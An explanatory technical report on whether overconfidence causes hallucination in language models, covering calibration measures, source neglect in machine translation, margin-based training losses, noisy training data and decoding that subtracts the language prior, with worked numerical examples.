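# Overconfidence of language models as a cause of hallucination, and methods proposed to prevent it

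## What hallucination, confidence and calibration mean

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. Chatbots, translation systems and automatic summarizers run on such models. Their output is usually fluent, but some of it is false, and some of it departs from a document the model should have followed. Researchers call both failures hallucination. Some dislike the word because it suggests disturbed perception, but it remains in common use.

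A common explanation for hallucination is that models are overconfident. Researchers have used "overconfident" for at least four different properties of a model, and fixing one may not change the others.

### How a model writes text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This is the next-token distribution. The chain rule of probability turns these one-step predictions into a probability for a whole text:

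$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. In translation and summarization, each token's probability also depends on the source text. The language prior is the probability of the next token given only the text written so far, without the source.

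During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the model's distribution equals the true one. If half of all writers continue a phrase in a certain way, the best prediction for that continuation is 50%, whether or not it is true. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a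 continuation is typical, not that it is correct.

A decoding rule then picks tokens from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best. Beam search suits translation, where the source text largely determines the output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature can sharpen the distribution before the draw (below 1) or flatten it (above 1). Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9.

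The decoding rule can cause errors by itself. Aboulalaâ calculates that with plain sampling, if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token depends on it.

### Unfaithful output and false output

The term hallucination entered this field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement that the input document does not support. When models began to answer questions without a document, it came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and shows how the last two meanings conflict. For example, if the input states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and the model answers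 that he is a fictional character with no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the source, so it is a hallucination only in the summarization sense.

*Faithfulness* usually means agreement with the source, and *factuality* means agreement with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes explicit that an output can be unfaithful whether or not it is factually correct. An output can also be faithful but false, such as an accurate summary of a mistaken article. Two further examples from Liu and colleagues are more typical. In one, a summary is unfaithful because it reports that a company beat analysts' expectations when the article reported a shortfall. In the other, a model with no document at hand falsely names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

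The meanings of *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination have also shifted. In summarization research, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. By that definition, a statement that has become false since training is not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues propose that every study name the reference against which it judges claims and decide in advance which source takes precedence when two conflict. This would help separate failures that can have quite different causes, since a model that contradicts its source had the right information in its input, while one that gets a Nobel laureate wrong may never have learned the fact.

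### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence is a number meant to give the chance that an answer is right. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen option. Free text is harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) handle this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model for a number directly.

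A model is calibrated if confidence matches accuracy: of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% are right. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

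$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented set of 100 answers in three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

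The ECE is 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.10 = 0.12. It does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it treats gaps in either direction alike. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this is 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08, which is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the highest.

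A calibrated model can still be wrong often. If the accuracies in the table had been 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, the ECE would be zero, but 34 of the 100 answers would be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, calibrated models must make errors.

Calibration also does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attached 58% to all 100 answers in the table would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding the mistakes. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

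### Four meanings of "overconfident"

**Source neglect.** In translation research, overconfidence can mean that a model follows its language prior when the source text calls for something else. *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* (Miao, Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way, applying it to the part of the translation model that predicts the next word from the translation so far. This definition does not compare confidence with accuracy.

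A next-token distribution is **over-sharp** when it gives its top token a higher probability than the token's actual frequency in that context. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The student did well in ...", which could continue with "physics", "maths" or "arts". A model that puts nearly all the probability on "physics" is over-sharp. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) equates confidence with low entropy, meaning little spread in the distribution. But low entropy is appropriate after "The capital of France is", where one token deserves almost all the probability. Guo and colleagues describe one way over-sharpness can arise. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the probabilities of its predictions.

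**Answer overconfidence** means that the model gives its answers a higher probability of being right than the fraction that are actually right. The probability applies to the meaning of a whole answer, which may take many tokens and be worded in many ways.

**Stated confidence is too high** when a model expresses more confidence, in words or as a number, than its accuracy justifies. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%.

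The evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence often differs from its internal probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions on classification tasks. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to commit to the answer or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, confidence from token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a verbal scale. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness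 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) locates signals of accuracy and stated confidence in a model's internal activity and finds that they point in almost unrelated directions.

In an invented example, each of four models has a different one of the four faults and none of the others. Each model receives 100 short notices about bridges. For each bridge, it must write one sentence giving the year the bridge opened, followed by its confidence as a percentage.

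| Only fault | Source of the year | Top next token: model's probability / real frequency | Answer: model's probability / share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source neglect | Language prior | 0.40 / 0.40 | 40% / 40% | 40% |
| Over-sharp distribution | Notice | 0.98 / 0.50 | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Answer overconfidence | Notice | 0.95 / 0.95 | 95% / 70% | 70% |
| Stated confidence too high | Notice | 0.70 / 0.70 | 70% / 70% | 95% |

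The model with source neglect writes a year that is typical for bridges, whatever the notice contains. That year happens to be right for 40 bridges, and the model's confidence is 40%, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it produces 60 hallucinations. The over-sharp model gets every year right and so hallucinates nothing, but its wording varies too little. It almost always begins "The bridge opened", while human writers would use "was opened" or "dates from" half the time.

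A model can be overconfident in its answers without being over-sharp. Suppose that for every bridge, 95% of human writers would give the same year, and the model has learned to give that year with a probability of 0.95. For 30 of the bridges, those writers confuse the end of construction with the opening, and the notice contains both dates. The model then predicts human text perfectly but is still overconfident about the facts. In the last row, the internal probabilities are fine and only the printed percentage is wrong.

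In practice, the four faults usually overlap. For example, if the whole answer is a single token and the training text is accurate, an over-sharp distribution at that token is an overconfident answer. Still, a result about one fault does not necessarily apply to the other three.

### The causal claim

This report examines the claim that overconfidence causes hallucination, and that a less overconfident model would therefore hallucinate less. Miao and colleagues assert that overconfidence causes source neglect, which they call the main reason for fluent but inadequate translations. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar claim about overly sharp distributions, which they trace to training that counts only one next token as correct.

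The weaker kind of evidence is a correlation in which models or tasks with more overconfidence also show more hallucination. For answer overconfidence and stated confidence, part of this correlation follows from the definition. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so extra false answers raise it unless confidence falls by the same amount. Michael and colleagues show this effect in a task where models predicted a person's age at death. When the prediction had to fall within one year of the truth, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of success was 9.6%. On easier versions, the models tended towards underconfidence. The difficulty of the one-year version caused the errors, and overconfidence appeared because confidence did not fall far enough. Missing knowledge could have the same effect. Comparing one model's individual answers to see whether the false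 ones come with high or low confidence is more informative, though a third factor could still affect both confidence and accuracy.

Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a model's confidence and see whether hallucination changes with it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity on questions where it had high confidence and on questions where it had low confidence. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked through multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. Adding it made the model decline less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that internal confidence affects whether a model answers, but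 it does not establish that overconfidence makes answers false.

Temperature scaling, a common method for improving calibration, divides all the scores behind a next-token distribution by the same number. This can remove most of the calibration error, but it does not change the order of the tokens, so under greedy decoding the model writes the same text, including any false statements. A new training method may both reduce overconfidence and teach the model new facts, which makes it unclear which change reduced the hallucinations. A convincing test of whether overconfidence causes hallucination would lower one named kind of overconfidence, keep the model's knowledge fixed, and count abstentions separately from wrong answers, because a model can also make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions.

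## Translation models that follow their own text instead of the source

Researchers began studying source neglect when neural machine translation replaced older statistical systems in the mid-2010s. In the standard design, an encoder converted the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder predicted each word of the translation from those vectors and the words it had already written. The decoder therefore had to convey the source while continuing its own text fluently. In source neglect, the decoder favors fluent continuation at the expense of conveying the source.

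### Early explanations of inadequate translations

*Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) linked the decoder's source input to adequacy, meaning how fully and correctly a translation conveys its source, and the text written so far to fluency. It proposed a gate that adjusts the balance between these two inputs for every word.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, gave a different explanation, that nothing in the design ensured that all the information in the source reached the translation. They trained an extra component to rebuild the source sentence from the decoder's internal states and counted its success as part of the translation's score. In a manual check of 200 Chinese–English translations, the share of source words left untranslated fell from 18.2% to 16.2%. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reported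 that rebuilding the source from internal states can be so easy that the loss for this task soon shrinks to almost nothing.

In *Neural Machine Translation with Adequacy-Oriented Learning* (2018), Kong, Tu and colleagues argued that the training objective is partly to blame because it favours fluency over adequacy. They rewarded the model for covering the source words that a human translation covers. In their example, the source reports that firefighters rescued a driver trapped in his car. The machine translation leaves out the rescue and covers only four of the seven source words that the human translation covers, so it scores 0.57.

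*Towards Enhancing Faithfulness for Neural Machine Translation* (Weng, Yu and colleagues, 2020) names the language prior as one of three possible causes of unfaithful translation. The other two are source passages that are hard to encode and a decoder that looks up the wrong part of the source. Weng and colleagues designed a training task to address each cause and measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. On English–German, BLEU rose from 27.37 to 28.00 with the encoder task alone, to 27.89 with the language-prior task alone, and to 27.70 with the lookup task alone. A professional translator also marked the errors in 100 Chinese–English translations. The ordinary model's output contained 59 passages that were missing or wrongly translated and 6 additions of repeated or useless text. With all three tasks, the counts fell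 to 46 and 1. The first count combines missing and mistranslated passages, so it does not show how much of the content was invented.

Miao and colleagues cite Tu, Kong and Weng for the claim that an overconfident language model causes inadequate translation. Of the three, only Weng and colleagues blame the language model directly, and they present this as a hypothesis.

### Exposure bias

During training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct preceding words. When it translates, it uses the words it has already generated, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that it makes models rely too much on their own previous words, because the preceding words are always correct in training.

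Researchers trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Given the German for "We found him", the standard model wrote "Do not pass it." It translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." Both outputs resemble the warnings in a medicine leaflet. Two evaluators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 33% on the unfamiliar subjects and 1% on medical text.

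Wang and Sennrich then continued the training with a method that avoids exposure bias, called minimum risk training. The model generates several candidate translations $\tilde{y}$ of a source sentence $x$, and training lowers their expected error against the human translation $y$:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}}P(\tilde{y}\mid x)\,\bigl(1-\text{BLEU}(\tilde{y},y)\bigr)$$

With minimum risk training, the hallucination rate on unfamiliar subjects fell from 33% to 26%. In a second pair of models, trained without label smoothing (a technique that discourages extreme probabilities), it fell from 35% to 29%. About four fifths of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can explain only part of the problem. The reduction could come from less exposure bias or from the change in loss, because minimum risk training also scores whole sentences instead of individual words.

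Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the standard model gave to the words of correct translations and to the words of random sentences from the medical test set. The correct translations scored clearly higher only in the first few words, and after that the random sentences scored about as well. Once a translation starts wrongly, continuing wrongly therefore lowers its score almost no more than continuing correctly would. This may also explain why a more thorough search produced more hallucinations. With label smoothing, the standard model hallucinated in 27% of cases under greedy decoding and in 39% when beam search kept 50 partial translations.

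*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured reliance on the preceding words directly, which these experiments did not. Its method traces a prediction back through the network and divides the credit among the words of the source and of the preceding translation, so that the two shares add up to 1. Minimum risk training and more training data both increased the source's share. When Voita and colleagues replaced the start of a translation with the start of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if the replacement was a single token. This supports the exposure-bias account, but the researchers imposed the wrong beginnings themselves, and a model's own hallucinations might arise differently.

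### The margin

Miao and colleagues turned the suspicion about the language prior into a number and then into a training method. For the correct next word $y_t$, taken from the human translation, they define the margin as

$$\Delta(t)=p_{\text{NMT}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-p_{\text{LM}}(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

The margin is the translation model's probability for a word, given the source $x$ and the preceding words $y_{<t}$, minus the language prior's probability for the same word. The prior can't be read directly from a translation model, so Miao and colleagues train a separate language model to approximate it. A large margin means that the source helped a great deal in predicting the word. The researchers take a small margin as a sign that the translation model may have degraded into a language model.

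In this invented example, a German sentence states that a museum closes on Thursday, and the translation so far is "The museum closes on". The first two rows show the margin for "Thursday" in a model that uses the source and in one that neglects it. The other rows show an easy function word and a word from a human translation of a different source sentence.

| Correct next word | Translation model | Language prior | Margin | Linear $\mathcal{M}$ | Quintic $\mathcal{M}$ | Loss with quintic $\mathcal{M}$ |
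|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday", source used | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.278 | 0.028 |
| "Thursday", source neglected | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| "the" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| Word from a mismatched pair | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

The last three columns come from the token-level loss that Miao and colleagues add to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

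$$\mathcal{L}_M=\sum_{t}\bigl(1-p_{\text{NMT}}(t)\bigr)\,\mathcal{M}(\Delta(t))$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a function that falls as the margin $\Delta$ grows. The linear form is $(1-\Delta)/2$, but they adopted the quintic form, $(1-\Delta^5)/2$. The multiplier $\lambda_M$ sets the strength of the added loss and was 5 for English–German and 8 for the other two language pairs.

"Thursday" in the second row and "the" in the third have the same margin, but only the first is a problem. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a small margin is normal for words such as determiners, which depend mostly on the preceding text. The weight $1-p_{\text{NMT}}$ therefore nearly cancels the loss for words that the model already predicts well. *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) adopted the same weight for summarization, noting that a small margin can mean that both models predict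 the word well. Even when the word's probability is low, a small margin does not prove that the model neglected the source. The model may have used the source fully and still given the right word a low probability, as could easily happen with a rare name.

### Dropping bad training pairs

Miao and colleagues found many negative margins in their training data, even though the source should make the correct word easier to predict. These were often concentrated in sentence pairs whose two sides did not match. In one Chinese–English pair, the Chinese sentence means that two people are twins but have completely different characters, while the English side is a question about how somebody's mother kept the peace between "these two very different men". More than half of the English tokens had negative margins.

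The sentence-level rule excludes a training pair if the share of its tokens with negative margins reaches a threshold, which was 30% for English–German and Chinese–English and 40% for English–French. The model rechecks the pairs as it learns, and the proportion it excluded rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

Miao and colleagues trained the models in two stages of 150,000 steps each. In the first, they trained the translation model and the language model together with some shared parameters, which kept the language model close to the prior inside the translation model. In the second, they froze the language model and trained the translation model further with the margin-based loss, either alone or with the sentence-level rule. The finished system translates without the language model, unlike methods that subtract the prior during generation.

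### What improved

BLEU rose on all three language pairs. The baseline and a jointly trained model without the margin-based loss both trained for the full 300,000 steps, so extra training does not explain the difference.

| BLEU | Baseline | Joint training only | Token-level loss | Loss and sentence rule | Total gain | Gain from joint training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.22 | 27.97 | 28.47 | 28.58 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
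| Chinese–English | 25.75 | 25.90 | 26.94 | 27.25 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| English–French | 41.07 | 41.14 | 41.56 | 41.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

On English–German, more than half of the gain came from training the two models together. On the other two language pairs, nearly all of the gain came from the margin-based methods.

Three annotators also rated translations of 100 Chinese–English sentences from 1 to 5. Average adequacy rose from 4.04 for the baseline to 4.12 with joint training, 4.26 with the token-level loss and 4.41 with the sentence-level rule as well. Fluency rose from 4.66 to 4.91, mostly with joint training. The adequacy ratings are the most relevant evidence in the study, but the sample is small, and Miao and colleagues report no significance test for them.

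Both methods widened the margins as intended. Across 100,000 Chinese–English training pairs, 12.45% of tokens had negative margins after joint training alone. The token-level loss reduced this to 10.17%. With the sentence-level rule it was 10.89%, probably because the model no longer learned from the mismatched pairs, where negative margins are common. The average margin rose from 0.33 to 0.44 with either method. These figures are weak evidence about causes, because with the language model frozen, a margin can widen only if the translation model gives the correct word a higher probability, and any successful training does that.

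Miao and colleagues did not measure how often their models hallucinated. Omissions and mistranslated words also lower adequacy ratings, and the paper's examples include both. In one, the baseline wrote "China said on Tuesday", which was not in the source, and left out the embassy website that the source named. The improved model corrected both errors. A rise in adequacy could therefore come mostly from fewer omissions or ordinary mistranslations.

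### Does the loss restrain the language prior?

The most successful form of the loss barely uses the language prior. The following calculation is this report's own and does not appear in the paper by Miao and colleagues. If the margin is between −0.5 and 0.5, its fifth power is between −0.031 and 0.031. The quintic $\mathcal{M}$ then stays between 0.484 and 0.516, and the loss for each word is close to

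$$\frac{1-p_{\text{NMT}}}{2},$$

whatever the language prior predicts.

Training responds to the slope of a loss, so the slope needs checking too. For a small increase in $p_{\text{NMT}}$, the simplified loss above falls at a rate of 0.5. The quintic loss falls at a rate of

$$\frac{1-\Delta^5}{2}+\frac{5}{2}\,\Delta^4\,(1-p_{\text{NMT}}).$$

For margins within 0.25 of zero, this value is between 0.50 and 0.51. It can reach 0.67 at a margin of −0.5, but only if the prior gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and the translation model gives it almost none. The method is meant to correct words with small margins, but for most of them the language prior makes almost no difference to what the model learns.

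Miao and colleagues tested several forms of $\mathcal{M}$ on Chinese–English translation. The middle column, calculated here from their formulas, gives the range of values each form takes for margins between −0.5 and 0.5. A narrow range means the prior has little effect on the size of the loss.

| Form of $\mathcal{M}$ | Range | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No margin-based loss (joint training only) | – | 25.90 |
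| Linear | 0.25 to 0.75 | 26.13 |
| Logarithmic, three settings | 0.28 to 0.72, narrowing to 0.45 to 0.55 | 26.07 to 26.24 |
| Cubic | 0.44 to 0.56 | 26.45 |
| Quintic | 0.484 to 0.516 | 26.94 |
| Quintic, without the weight $1-p_{\text{NMT}}$ | 0.484 to 0.516 | 25.85 |

The form with the narrowest range gave the best result. The gain disappeared without the weight $1-p_{\text{NMT}}$, when the quintic loss is almost flat for small margins and gives the model little to learn from. Both results would be expected if the improvement came from the weight, which does not involve the language prior.

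Miao and colleagues interpret the results differently. They suggest that most of the room for improvement lies at margins between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the quintic form does better because it changes more gently there. They consider the weight indispensable because it directs training towards words the model has not yet learned. The comparison may also favour the quintic form, since they describe tuning $\lambda_M$ for each language pair but not for each form of $\mathcal{M}$. Training with $(1-p_{\text{NMT}})/2$ and no language model would help decide between the two interpretations, but they report no such experiment.

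The simplified loss could improve translations without making the model neglect the source any less. When it is added to cross-entropy with $\lambda_M=8$, it multiplies the usual training signal for a word by $1+4p_{\text{NMT}}$. The signal triples for a word with a probability of 0.5 and barely changes for one with a probability of 0.01. Words in mismatched sentence pairs tend to have low probabilities, so they would have relatively less influence on training.

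The method could also make the model's distribution too sharp. Suppose human translators choose one of two words 60% of the time and the other 40%. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the model gives the first word a probability of 60%. With the simplified loss added, the total is lowest at 75%. A method designed to reduce source neglect might therefore make the model overconfident in another sense, by giving likely words too much probability.

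### Mismatched training pairs as a cause

The sentence-level rule has clearer support because other researchers tested what it targets experimentally. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 deliberately mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 German–English pairs. They then checked by hand how each model translated 21 sentences from the collection that had supplied the mismatched material.

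The model trained without added noise hallucinated on none of the 21 sentences. When each added source sentence had its own unrelated translation, the hallucination rate was 33%. When the same few unrelated translations recurred with many different sources, the rate was 43%, and most of these outputs were exact copies of a training sentence. For instance, a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation was translated as a football player's remark about a victory. When the same source sentences recurred with many different translations, 76% of the outputs were hallucinations that repeated phrases.

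This is stronger evidence of a cause than Miao and colleagues offer for overconfidence, because Raunak and colleagues changed one thing and counted the hallucinations. The percentages are rough, since a single sentence changes them by almost five points. The test was also severe, because the models trained on noisy data had seen sentences from that collection only with wrong translations. In the English-to-German direction, the first two kinds of noise produced rates of only 14% and 10%.

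The noise barely changed BLEU on the ordinary test set, which was 33.65 without it and between 33.26 and 34.03 with it. A model can therefore become seriously prone to hallucination while its BLEU score barely changes. For the same reason, the BLEU gains from the margin-based methods don't show whether those methods reduced hallucination.

Mismatched training pairs can make a model ignore the source even if it has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose 1% of the training pairs are mismatched, and a translation begins with words that open an unrelated sentence once in 100,000 cases but a correct translation of this source only once in 100 million. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this pair is mismatched is then 91%. The source is probably useless for predicting the rest, so the best prediction follows the language prior. This example is invented, but the same effect may explain why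 Wang and Sennrich found that random sentences score well after their first few words. Such a model would be well calibrated to its training data, and the remedy would be better data.

### How much models use the source when they hallucinate

If hallucination comes from following the language prior, the source should have less influence on hallucinated translations than on correct ones. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested this with the measure that Voita and colleagues used. They misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted a stray token in English source sentences, and collected 2,200 cases in which such a change made the Chinese translation completely wrong. In one case, a sentence about an American election with a few letters missing was translated as a notice about moderators'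 right to delete comments.

The source's share of the influence was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the correct translations, by about 0.1. The decoder normally draws on different source words as it proceeds, but in the hallucinations it kept drawing on the same few words, mostly near the start of the sentence. A small detector based on these patterns also recognised hallucinations that occurred without any tampering, with an AUROC of 0.91 for German–English and 0.97 for English–Chinese.

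Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, reported a result more favourable to the source-neglect account. They used 3,415 German–English translations labelled by professionals, including 323 hallucinations, none provoked by altering the source. A low source share, calculated with a newer technique, was very good at identifying translations with no connection to the source. With the threshold set to catch 90% of these, 67.4% of the flagged translations were correct detections, against 31.0% when the detector used the translation's probability. For all hallucinations, including partly faithful and repetitive ones, the figures were 12.5% and 13.9%, so the source share had no advantage.

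The two studies used different measures and collected hallucinations in different ways, and either difference could explain the conflict. Hallucinations provoked by small changes to the source may have a separate cause. Raunak and colleagues inserted common words at the start of training sentences and triggered hallucinations in 42 of the 100 sentences that their model had memorized most strongly, but in only 2 of 100 others. The results support source neglect as an explanation for the most extreme hallucinations but not for hallucinations in general, because a decoder can draw heavily on the source and still translate it wrongly. Increasing the source's total influence would not help a decoder that keeps relying on the same few source words.

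### Translation with large language models

Much translation research has since moved to large language models, which usually have no separate encoder and process the source and their own translation as one continuous text. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) still attributes their unfaithful translations to too little focus on the source. *M²PO* (2025) identifies hallucination and omission as the two main failures of faithfulness and notes that fluent wording often hides both.

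Large language models make different translation errors from older systems. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites a comparison covering 100 translation directions, in which the models' hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, superfluous text and failed attempts to translate. But the models still produce some fluent sentences unrelated to the source. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English and found hallucinations throughout the output for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages that the models handled very poorly. In many cases, every translation of a set of medical conversations was invented. The invented text often had religious themes, and a few of the inventions were built around a single key word from the source, similar to the fixation on a few source words that Xu and colleagues had measured in older systems.

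## Subtracting the language prior when text is generated

Miao and colleagues retrained a translation model using the margin, which compares predictions with and without the source. Other researchers make the same kind of comparison during generation, without changing the model's parameters. At each step, they compute the next-token distribution with and without the source and favor the tokens that the source makes more likely. The source can be a sentence to translate, an article to summarize, a document that should contain the answer to a question, or an image to describe.

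### The shared formula

Let $x$ be the source and $h$ everything else in the input, meaning the question or instruction and the text written so far. The pointwise mutual information between a token $y$ and the source is

$$\text{PMI}(y;x\mid h)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,h)}{p(y\mid h)}.$$

It is positive if the source raises the token's probability, zero if the source makes no difference, and negative if the source lowers it. Most methods add this quantity, with a weight $\alpha$, to the ordinary log-probability:

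$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x,h)+\alpha\,\text{PMI}(y;x\mid h)=(1+\alpha)\log p(y\mid x,h)-\alpha\log p(y\mid h)$$

The last term subtracts the language prior. Turning the scores back into probabilities gives a new distribution, and any decoding rule can then pick tokens from it:

$$q(y)\propto p(y\mid x,h)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x,h)}{p(y\mid h)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced this formula, for context-aware decoding, to be used with documents. In the paper's example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a LLaMA model asked how many times Argentina has won still answers "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. The probabilities below are invented, and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

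| Token | With document | Without document | Ratio | $q$ at $\alpha=0.5$ | $q$ at $\alpha=1$ | $q$ at $\alpha=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.55 | 0.899 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| "Three" | 0.44 | 0.100 | 4.4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| "Four" | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The document raises the probability of "Three" from 10% to 44%, but ordinary greedy decoding still picks "Two". With $\alpha=1$, each probability in the first column is multiplied by its ratio, which gives 0.34, 1.94 and 0.10. Dividing these by their total of 2.37 gives the new probabilities, and "Three" is now the most likely answer. "Three" is more likely than "Two" for any $\alpha$ above about 0.11.

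Too large a weight causes a different error. At $\alpha=6$ the highest-scoring token is "Four", whose probability grew tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. Some methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which excludes every token whose probability with the source is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of one tenth, the cutoff here is 5.5%, which excludes "Four".

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to $p(x\mid y,h)$, the strength of the document's evidence for the token, so $q$ is proportional to the prior times $p(x\mid y,h)^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, the decoder counts the document's evidence twice. This corrects a model that gives the document half the weight it deserves, but it would make a model that already weighs the document properly overconfident in it.

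### Summaries

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) suggested that an uncertain summarization model falls back on text that was common in its training data. They therefore subtract the prior only at steps where the entropy of the next-token distribution, $H$, reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x,h)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H\ge\tau\}\,\log p(y\mid h)$$

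The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a single step, this ranks tokens in the same order as the shared formula with $\lambda=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The researchers trained a separate language model on the articles and summaries to provide the prior.

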